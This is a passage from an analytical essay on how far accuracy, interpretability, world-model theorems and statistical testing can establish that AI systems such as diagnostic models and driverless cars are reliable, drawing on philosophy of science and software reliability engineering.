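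A high test score is not enough for reliability in this sense, as Durán (2025) shows in *Beyond transparency* with a notorious example. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they retrained it with the labels shuffled at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that it had not simply memorised the photographs. This test shows that something in the pictures was associated with the original labels, but it does not identify what. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West pointed out that the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly, so the network may have been detecting smiles.

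Durán objects instead that the network had no connection with anything researchers know about crime. He therefore looks for three kinds of evidence of reliability: good technical performance, a basis in existing scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other experts. BenevolentAI, a system for finding new uses for drugs, does better on these criteria. It drew on known relations between genes, diseases and drugs to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for Covid-19. Other doctors then warned that baricitinib could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the developers accepted limits on who should take it.

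This kind of reliabilism requires more than a count of successes. Durán defines reliability by how a system would perform over a suitable range of cases, and he treats its builders' understanding of the subject as part of the evidence. But he admits that he has no rule for weighing different kinds of evidence, so two hospitals could apply his theory to the same system and disagree. Both might be right, since he also thinks a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, agreed with local doctors much less often in South Korea and Denmark than its American reputation suggested. A more recent statement of the theory, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), claims only that reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to use an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can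 overturn.

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned whether the "black box problem" is as important as it is taken to be. She argued that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, and that there are often other ways to achieve those goals. Somebody worried about discrimination, for example, can compare how a system treats different groups without knowing how it works inside. This is a good argument about discrimination, where there are usually plenty of outcomes to compare. It is weaker for catastrophic failures, another reason people give for wanting interpretability, because a system fit for a high-stakes setting should have produced hardly any failures to study.

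### A doctor with an unusual patient

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that people who use AI cannot avoid the question of understanding. They oppose three groups. Indifferentists, among whom they count Krishnan, say it doesn't matter how a model reaches its answers as long as the answers are good. Deflationists say that language models never understand anything and that mathematics and statistics can describe them completely. Anthropomorphisers apply the word "understand" to models just as they would to people.

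Their main argument, which they call the reintroduction argument, is directed at the deflationists. Its conclusion is that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones without the concept of understanding will end up bringing the concept back under another name. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor asks a model about a puzzling patient and receives a surprising diagnosis. She has to decide how far to trust it.
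2. A mathematical description of the model is no help, because the same description applies whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd.
3. A benchmark score of 95% is not enough either, because a model that relies on shortcuts could achieve it.
4. The model's record on similar patients would be more useful. But which patients count as similar depends on what is causing the illness, and that is what she wanted the model to tell her.
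5. She therefore needs something that carries over from past cases to this one, which means asking about the process that produces the answers.
6. To say which processes deserve trust, she will have to mention things like responding to the real causes of a disease, or remaining right when irrelevant details change. These are what philosophers mention when they say what understanding is.

Queloz and Beckmann argue, against those who anthropomorphise language models, that the ordinary concept of understanding fits these models badly. A person who can explain a rule can usually follow it, but researchers have found that a model may do one without the other. They propose instead that a model understands a case when its answer comes from "sound circuitry", internal machinery that matches the structure of the subject and controls the output.

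The difficulty about similar patients, which philosophers call the reference class problem, is much older than AI. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that one event can belong to many classes, each giving it a different probability. He recommended using the narrowest class with suitable statistics, a rule that *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* illustrates with a patient who has jaundice. Suppose the doctor's patient is 74 and has unexplained jaundice, and a hospital has the following invented record for its diagnostic model.

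| Class of patients | Correct diagnoses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,900 of 2,000 | 95% |
| Over 70 | 485 of 500 | 97% |
| Unexplained jaundice | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Over 70 with unexplained jaundice | 2 of 3 | 67% |

The narrowest class has only three patients, and two successes among them are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The broader classes have more data but include many patients who are less like her. Age and jaundice also may not be the features that matter, since the decisive fact could be a recent holiday. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that data can never reveal one individual's probability, only the average over a large enough class.

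### When the next patient is like the last ones

The argument is much weaker when a system always works under the same conditions and has been tested on many cases from them. For example, a clinic that screens people with diabetes for eye disease might always use the same camera, serve the same town, and have checked the system's results on 50,000 earlier patients. The next patient is in effect a random member of the same population. The clinic has to decide whether to use the system for everyone, so it needs an average over all patients and doesn't have to decide which earlier ones are similar to the next. It does have to count missed disease separately from false alarms.

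*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets of cases they care about. That works for the eye clinic, but it doesn't help a doctor who can't say which set her patient belongs to, or a clinic whose new camera has changed the set without anyone noticing. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe models that were highly accurate in training and then failed unexpectedly in the real world, so it isn't safe to assume that the operating domain is fixed.

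Even the doctor with the puzzling patient has more options than Queloz and Beckmann give her. She could define the class by how patients reached her instead of by their diseases, so that she can tell this patient belongs to it without knowing what is wrong. A hospital can record the patients who puzzled an experienced doctor enough to consult the model, and later check how often the model was right. If it was right about 70 of the last 100, she has some reason to give its next answer a 70% chance of being right, unless something sets this patient apart. However, the class mixes many diseases, and 70% may be too low to act on.

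She could also order a test. A surprising diagnosis usually implies something that a blood sample or a scan can confirm, and she doesn't need much trust in a suggestion she can easily check. The reintroduction argument is most persuasive when no such test exists, when there is no time for one, as in an emergency, or when a system acts without human approval.

### Whether tracking causes is more than reliability

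A reliabilist can also reply to the conclusion that the doctor must ask about causes. A system that responds to the real causes of a disease will be right in more circumstances, including those in which the usual correlations no longer hold. On this view, "tracks causal structure" just means "is reliable over a wider range". People can often test for this wider reliability without looking inside the system, by changing a condition and checking whether the answers stay right. Freiesleben and Grote similarly define robustness, without mentioning understanding, as the relative stability of something, such as a model's accuracy, under specific interventions.

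Queloz and Beckmann's own definition of soundness also depends heavily on reliability. Circuitry is sound only relative to a task and a range of cases, and within that range it must give correct answers with corresponding reliability if it is in control. Somebody still has to decide whether the new patient falls within the range. Soundness is also difficult to check, because an investigator has to know the structure of a disease already to confirm that a model's machinery matches it. This is feasible for a well-studied disease, but nobody knows the structure of the puzzling patient's disease, so the doctor who looks inside the model meets much the same obstacle as when she looked for similar patients.

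They could reply that investigators can check the machinery on known diseases and then trust it on unfamiliar ones. That is reasonable, especially if the same machinery handles many different diseases. But it still means inferring from past cases to a new one, as relying on a track record does.

Part of their argument still holds, though. Two programs might predict the tides in a harbour, one by looking them up in a table that covers the next ten years and the other by calculating them from the positions of the moon and sun and the shape of the sea bed. Their records will be equally good for ten years. But anyone who knows how the programs work can say in advance that the table will be useless in the eleventh year and wrong as soon as engineers deepen the harbour, while someone who has only the records can learn this only after the table fails.

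Vandenburgh similarly argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) that a reliable model may still not give its users knowledge. Philosophers often say that someone knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. A network that identifies criminals by detecting smiles could easily have been wrong, because a different photographer would have been enough to mislead it.

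If understanding means grasping what would happen if conditions changed, then a system that reliably gives right answers about changed conditions understands, however it works internally. On this definition, the two sides disagree more about what evidence would show that a system understands than about what to want from it. Queloz and Beckmann would look for that evidence inside the system where possible, while Durán relies on testing, expert knowledge and scientific debate.

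### Useful falsehoods on both sides

Elgin's felicitous falsehoods, such as the ideal gas law, are evidence that understanding doesn't require exact truth. A falsehood is felicitous when it ignores only what makes no difference for the purpose at hand and so brings out a feature that the model shares with the real thing. Durán borrows her idea of truth as adequacy for a purpose, so both sides of the debate can accept approximations.

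Some inaccurate models support understanding better than others. Durán mentions Ptolemy's ancient model of the heavens, which predicted the positions of the planets well although it was wrong about how they move. Newton's theory is also false, but when astronomers in the 1840s found Uranus straying from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier could use the theory to work out how another planet beyond Uranus would affect its orbit. He calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the spot. An astronomer using Ptolemy's model could have adjusted the circles until they fitted Uranus's path, and would have had no reason to look for Neptune.

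Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, which was also straying slightly from its predicted orbit, and predicted a planet close to the sun that doesn't exist. Newton's theory was too inaccurate so close to the sun, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a different theory of gravity. So a person with real understanding can also rely on an approximation where it is too inaccurate. Physicists can now say where Newton's theory becomes inaccurate and by how much. A neural network may contain equally useful simplifications, but its users have no list of what it leaves out.

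### Evidence that links a model to its subject

The philosopher Emily Sullivan takes a position between the two camps. In a 2022 paper, she argued that "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model with the thing it is supposed to be about, limits what people can learn from the model more than its complexity or opacity does. She contrasts a network that classifies moles with one said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Both are opaque, but dermatologists have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, while very little evidence supports a link between the shape of a face and sexual orientation.

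Sullivan was writing about how scientists use models to understand the world, so applying her idea to safety extends it. Her idea explains fairly well why Wu and Zhang's network deserves no trust despite its score. It is also consistent with London's view that opacity alone is not a good reason to reject a system, but it requires more than accuracy.

Even when a link is real, the network may not be using it. Researchers at Stanford who had built a well-known mole classifier later reported that it was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them, so rulers had been a good clue in the training pictures. This did not weaken the evidence that moles and cancer are related, but evidence is useful for safety only if it concerns the cues the network responds to. Finding those cues means either looking inside the network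 or testing it on pictures with the rulers removed.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions at all. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she criticises the common practice of building an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. If the explanation always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore sometimes be wrong about what the original does, and users can't tell when. She also calls it a myth "that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability", because a readable model is often just as accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful items like age or blood pressure.

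Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program with secret workings that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will offend again. Rudin and her colleagues found three short rules that were about as accurate. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anybody with more than three. A defendant can read these rules and object to them, but the predictions are still not good, since both methods are wrong about a third of the time.

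Durán and Jongsma wonder whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of having AI. That seems too quick, since simple models do well on some kinds of data. But Rudin claims only that accuracy and interpretability don't *necessarily* conflict. They may still conflict for images, where individual pixels have no meaning that a short rule could use. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem in medicine insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or that doctors and machines decide well together, so whether it is a problem can vary from case to case.

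Both sides can cite a project on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that derived readable rules from the same records produced one linking asthma to a *lower* risk of death. The link was real in the records, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody could see. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, reported with colleagues in 2015 that a newer kind of readable model was about as accurate as the best opaque ones, and that doctors could find the asthma term in it and correct it.

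London interprets the case differently. The records could show how likely patients were to die given the care they usually received, and the network predicted this correctly. The mistake would have been to use its predictions to decide who needs that care. He concludes that hospitals should use a model only for the decisions for which they have tested it. But if a hospital had tested the network alongside the doctors without acting on its predictions, patients with asthma would have gone on receiving intensive care and surviving, and the predictions would have stayed accurate. The error would have shown up in the outcomes only once the hospital used the predictions to decide whom to admit, when some of those patients might have died at home.

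The researchers found the problem before that could happen because they could read the rule, which strongly supports Rudin. But London warns that people easily mistake a readable association for a cause. The researchers rejected the rule because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Someone who didn't know that could have read the same rule and believed it.

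## Mathematical results on what a competent system must have learned

A reliabilist can reply to Queloz and Beckmann that tracking causes just means staying reliable over a wider range of conditions. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves something close to this for a restricted class of decisions. It shows that any system that copes well with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximately correct account of what causes what. If this applied to real systems, a hospital could infer from good enough performance that a system had learned how a disease works. Whether it applies depends on the details of this theorem and several later ones.

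### Regret, interventions and causal models

The theorems concern agents, which are systems that make decisions to achieve an objective. An agent's regret is the gap between its average result and the best average result any method could achieve with the same information. If the best possible method labels 95 scans in 100 correctly and a system labels 93 correctly, the system's regret is 2 scans in 100. Regret includes only avoidable errors, so someone who guesses fair coin tosses and is wrong half the time has zero regret.

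An intervention is a change made to one part of the world from outside. A falling barometer usually means that a storm is coming, but a sailor who forces the needle back up doesn't affect the storm. A causal model represents which things affect which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict the results of interventions. It consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a set of probabilities for each thing given its direct causes. Records of barometer readings and storms aren't enough by themselves to determine which way the arrow points, because the two could be just as closely correlated whichever one caused the other.

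### Working out causes from an agent's decisions

In an invented example, a system has to report each morning whether a valve stuck overnight. It can't see the valve, and it scores 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one. The valve sticks on 20% of nights. Engineers now jam it on a random share m of nights and tell the system what m is. The valve is then stuck with probability m + (1 − m) × 0.2, and a perfect system starts reporting "stuck" when this passes one half, at m = 0.375. Somebody who sees only where the reports switch can work backwards:

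natural rate = (0.5 − m) / (1 − m) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2

The engineers can also repeat the experiment while heating the pipe to prevent frost. If the switch moves to m = 0.474, the valve sticks on only about 5% of frost-free nights, so frost is one of the causes.

An imperfect system might switch a little too early or too late. If its regret can be as high as 0.1 per report, we can infer only that the natural rate is between 11% and 27%. Reducing the maximum regret tenfold, to 0.01, narrows the range roughly tenfold, to between about 19% and 21%.

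Richens and Everitt proved a general version of this. They considered an agent that keeps its regret low under every simple intervention, such as fixing a variable or shifting it by a set amount, and under every random mixture of such interventions. The agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the outcome, including variables the agent never observes. The model is exact if the regret is zero, but when the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find decisions with low regret under these interventions. For such tasks, the result comes close to proving the reliabilist's reply.

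The agent in this theorem knows which change has taken place, just as the system knew m. This makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least as much knowledge. Other assumptions are more restrictive. The best decision must depend on the state of the world, and the theorem leaves out some finely balanced cases, such as a cause that changes how much the results vary but not their average.

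The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the things that determine the outcome. Steering a car violates this assumption, but labelling a scan doesn't, because the label doesn't change the tumour. The pneumonia network would have violated it once a hospital used its predictions to decide whom to admit. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the theorem to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs.

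Their result also limits what a system can learn from records. If a system needs a causal model to cope with change, and its training data fit several causal models equally well, no training method can guarantee that it will cope. More data of the same kind won't help, so the system needs either data from changed conditions or an assumption that rules out the wrong models. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment on them to find out what has changed, so she has to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

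### Agents that can pursue many goals

Driving and nursing consist of long sequences of actions, each of which changes the situation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents that act in such sequences. The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, where each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. It also assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in and chooses its actions without randomness. A world model here is a list of estimated transition probabilities.

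This agent pursues goals made up of steps, and a goal's depth is its number of steps. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success can fall short of the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 72% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 80% of the time. The theorem assumes that this limit holds for every goal up to some depth, though the proof uses only a small set of those goals.

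Some of the goals offer a choice. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If it tries the repair, it has in effect judged the repair more likely to succeed. An examiner can learn much more by offering many such choices and varying the odds.

Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. An examiner gives the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. For k = 2, red has a 38% chance of success and blue has 62%, so a perfect robot presses blue. For k = 3, red has a 65% chance, so it presses red. Because the robot switches at k = 3, the examiner can estimate the door's probability as 3/10 without looking inside the robot or watching it push anything.

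Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, and pressing the button adds one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. If p is the true transition probability and n is the depth, Richens and colleagues proved that

error of the estimate ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals. The result is quite strong for common transitions. At a goal depth of 101 and a negligible failure rate, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.5 is within about 0.07 of the true value.

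### Why rare transitions can be missing

For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at the same depth is smaller, about 0.014, but it is larger than the probability itself. The table applies the formula to other cases, again assuming a negligible failure rate.

| Transition probability | Largest error at depth 101 | Error relative to the probability | Depth needed to bring the error within 10% of the probability |
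|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 14% | 201 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 42% | 1,801 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 141% | 19,801 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 447% | 199,801 |

These are guaranteed limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller. Richens and colleagues also derive a faster rate of improvement for agents that rarely fail, but it holds only when the number of attempts times p(1 − p) is well above 1. With a probability p of 0.01 and 50 attempts, the product is about 0.5, so the faster rate does not apply.

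The door test shows why it is hard to test what an agent has learned about rare events. Suppose the examiner asks instead about a fault that occurs on 1% of attempts. The chance of no fault in 50 attempts is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so a perfect agent should choose "at most k faults" every time, even when k is zero. It should make the same choices for any fault probability below about 1.4%, including zero, so an agent that had learned nothing about the fault could pass.

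A system can therefore perform well on average without having learned about rare, dangerous transitions. Suppose a hospital robot can carry blood samples along a corridor that is always safe or through a shortcut where one trip in 1,000 ends in a collision. If it always takes the shortcut, its failure rate on that goal is 0.1%. This is well within the limit of a hospital that allows 1%, but at 1,000 trips a day the hospital can expect an average of one collision a day. Like the accuracy figure for the headache patients, the failure rate also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a collision or a dropped sample.

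A more basic difficulty with applying this theorem to high-stakes settings is that it assumes the agent can get from any state of the world to any other. The agent has to keep returning to the same situation for another attempt, which death and other irreversible harms make impossible. The assumption is easier to satisfy in a simulator, where a programmer can restart the world after each crash.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent, however much it trained, failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main condition. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from about 0.16 for the least trained agents to 0.03 for the most trained.

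The result is encouraging for people who want to extract models from imperfect agents. However, the error is an average over all transitions, which could hide bad estimates of a few rare ones. The researchers also gave the agents explicit world models to plan with, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents without a built-in model learn one.

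### Agents that look only one step ahead

An agent that pursues only immediate results can choose perfectly even if no one can recover a world model from its choices. If its goal is to make a room warmer in the next minute, it needs to have learned only that switching the heater on is more likely to work than leaving it off. It will make the same choice whether the heater works 60% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues proved that such choices put no limit on any single transition probability. Their proof uses a world in which every action has the same effect, so every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are. The agent's success is therefore not evidence that it has a world model, though it may have one.

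Many high-stakes systems give only single answers, such as a diagnosis or a warning. Success at giving such answers under unchanged conditions implies very little about what a system has learned. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers single decisions, but only because it requires the system to have low regret when conditions change.

Pursuing new goals in the same world also takes less knowledge than coping with a changed world. An agent can choose among several drugs if it has learned how often each one leaves patients with both a fever and a fast pulse. It can do this without knowing whether the fever causes the fast pulse, so it might be wrong about how a new fever treatment would affect the pulse. An agent may therefore need more than the world model in the 2025 theorem to be right about changed conditions.

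### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent's choices involve no randomness and that it sees the whole state of the world. The first is usually false of language models, which choose their words partly at random, and the second is false of drivers, who cannot see round corners. Without these assumptions, it is still possible to recover transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but less accurately. For 50 attempts and a negligible failure rate, the bound on the error is about 0.11 for a transition with probability 0.5 and 0.046 for one with probability 0.01, which is more than four times the probability itself.

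For randomised agents, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons has at least half the best possible chance of success, so it would qualify if the theorem allowed a failure rate of one half, even though its choices would contain no information about the door.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states of the world, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. It can also do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice, since it has unlimited time. He points out that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes need not have learned anything about the hidden world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. These limits weaken the result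 in practice, because hospitals and railways usually set goals based on what somebody can measure, and they can't wait indefinitely.

Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The examiner only has to ask whether the agent would rather have an event happen a certain number of times in a row or not happen a certain number of times in a row, and the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer. But rare events still need long goals. If an event has a 1% chance, a perfect agent will bet on 458 attempts in a row without it rather than one attempt with it, and its choice switches only at 459.

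### Certifying a model one piece at a time

A single limit on failure over all goals may be too much to ask. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state will exceed any such limit once the goals are long enough. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance of success at each repetition of a task has about 37% of the best chance of completing 100 repetitions in a row, and less than 1% of the best chance of completing 500. The 2025 theorem still applies to goals of limited depth, but a long enough list of goals will contain one that the agent is bad at.

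They instead certify individual transitions. For each one, an examiner offers the agent a series of choices between exactly r occurrences and exactly r + 1, and uses the answers to narrow the transition's probability to a range. The transition passes if its true probability lies within that range. With 50 trials and a negligible failure rate, the error for a certified transition is at most about 0.01, whether the transition is common or rare. That is one-seventh of the earlier bound for a transition with probability 0.5, but for one with probability 0.01, the error could still be about as large as the probability itself.

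The examiner also has to know the true probability beforehand, or have a good estimate of it. This is easy for a door in a simulator, but the probability of a rare and dangerous event may be unknown.

Even with the right figure, an agent that has badly underestimated a danger can pass a short test. In a test with 50 trials, the lowest range runs from 0 to 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose a fault happens once in 100 attempts, but the agent chooses as if it happened once in a million. It will prefer fewer faults in every question, so its answers will fall in the lowest range. The true rate is also in that range, so the fault will pass the check. The procedure will estimate the rate as 0.0098, the middle of the range, which is accurate only because the true rate happens to be close to it.

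In a simulated maze of 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often went round in circles when asked to write on the paper. Certification therefore identified the places where the agent could plan reliably, though this agent too planned with an explicit model. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues tested the accuracy of the estimates only on transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, which leaves out rare transitions.

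Certified transitions amount to a very detailed operating domain, and Lu and colleagues recommend relying on the agent only within it. They also proved that inferring a world model from behaviour is risky without an outside check. If an agent fails at a set of goals, a false model of the world can be constructed in which the same behaviour would have been nearly optimal. An observer who assumes that the agent is competent may then adopt that model.

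### Recoverable information and understanding

An agent may not use a model even if somebody can recover one from its choices. An astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from the ten-year tide table, but the program that looks up tides in the table does not reason about the moon. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, encodes a world model. They do not claim that the agent plans with that model, or make "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows.

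Richens and Everitt go further and write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean learning a causal model. On the working definition, their agent understands by assumption, because it already makes good decisions under every relevant change. Anyone who could confirm this in advance would hardly need the theorem to decide whether the system was safe. The theorem is more useful in reverse. If an investigator can show that a system's decisions lack the information in a causal model, the system must do badly under some change, and engineers can look for that change.

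The theorems may eventually be more useful to the people responsible for a system. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to a study they cite, has not improved biochemists' understanding of how proteins fold. If engineers could extract a causal model from a system like that, they could read and challenge it. But even the 20-state world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions to ask about, and a busy road has far too many for anyone to list.

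None of these theorems shows that a deployed system meets its conditions. The 2025 theorem and both of its extensions assume that probabilities stay fixed, but on a road they change with the weather and the traffic. The agents that Richens and colleagues simulated did not stay within a limit on failure even in a world of 20 states. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a trained model has a coherent world model.

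## What a track record can prove, and the record of driverless cars

People can count how often a system fails even if they can't tell whether it has a coherent world model. Most passengers trust airliners on roughly this basis, without knowing how wings produce lift. How much people can learn from this count depends mainly on how rare failures must be.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose a railway is testing an automatic brake that may fail no more than once in 10,000 uses. Call the tolerated failure probability p. If the brake really failed with probability p each time, and each trial were independent of the others, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)^n. Engineers can keep testing until this chance has dropped to 5%:

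(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. For a p of 1 in 10,000, the brake has to work about 30,000 times in a row. The engineers can then claim with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. This means that a brake that didn't meet it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the brake meets the requirement, because that also depends on how likely this was before the test. One failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

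The same formula works for failures per hour. Some aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours, and showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that the system stays the same throughout. The Patriot battery at Dhahran could have passed any number of eight-hour tests and still failed in use, because its timing error grew the longer it ran.

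### Why testing can't reach the strictest requirements

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion, a limit ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. Testers running one copy of the software would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would only cut the wait to 114 years.

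Some engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by extrapolating. A program fails less often as programmers fix its bugs, so a curve fitted to the early fixes might show how reliable it will become. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on less than 0.08% after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the curve and found that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But finding the last of those bugs would require running the program for about 340,000 years (by coincidence, the same figure as above).

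Another idea was to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, presumably because different programmers find the same things difficult.

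A long test may not reveal that versions can fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed the versions failed independently would think the system was about 300 times more reliable than it was.

Testing is much more practical for a system that has to respond only rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing for the same requirement takes about 16 months. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which should rarely have to act, is closer to this case than a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. However, testers need a way to check whether each of the millions of outputs is right, and checking a diagnosis may take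 an expert or a biopsy.

Littlewood and Strigini independently reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They still thought it was right in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), although cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Doubts about whether the testing equipment could be trusted had become more important. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand, while the one proposed for a later British reactor needed 1 in a billion.

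Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit on how much reliability anyone can prove, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, though other writers often credit them with one. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible. If nobody can prove that a system meets its requirement, they think people should either refuse the system or openly accept a larger risk, a choice that is political as well as technical.

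### What prior knowledge is worth

The 3/p rule doesn't account for anything engineers knew before the test. If they had proved mathematically that the brake's software follows its specification, for example, they might think it 90% likely that the software will never fail. Littlewood and Strigini regard proofs and careful debugging as evidence that software will never fail, not as evidence of any particular failure rate.

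Researchers at City University in London, including Littlewood and Strigini, have developed a cautious way of combining such a belief with test results, called conservative Bayesian inference. Let θ be the chance, before testing, that the system is perfect. The remaining chance, 1 − θ, covers all the ways in which it might be flawed, and the engineers may have no idea how likely each one is. They therefore assume the worst case, which is a failure probability only just above the tolerated value p, since that flaw would be the hardest to expose. After n trials without a failure,

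chance that the system meets the requirement = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

This is a probability that the system is good enough, which the confidence figure from the 3/p rule is not. The table shows how many trials it takes to reach 95% when p is 1 in 10,000.

| Chance of perfection before testing | Trials without failure needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,000 |
| 50% | about 29,000 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
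| 95% | none |

So engineers who understand the design well need only about a quarter of the testing. But if the target is one failure in a billion hours, they would still need about 85,000 years of testing, even with 90% prior confidence. At that level, nearly all the assurance has to come from knowledge of the design.

Perfection is also valuable for systems that will be used for a long time. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands will fail about 100 times in a million demands. But if there is a 90% chance that a system is perfect, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail.

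The method depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so even for ordinary software the 90% is partly a guess. There is little reason to believe that a large neural network is perfect. Engineers could start from a more modest belief, such as that a car's crash rate is below some target, but they would still need grounds for it from outside the test.

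### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

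The company claims that its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It claims an 82% reduction both in crashes with any reported injury and in those that set off an airbag. The 95% figure corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Such a small count makes the estimate less precise, but if chance is the only source of error, the true reduction is very probably between about 85% and 99%.

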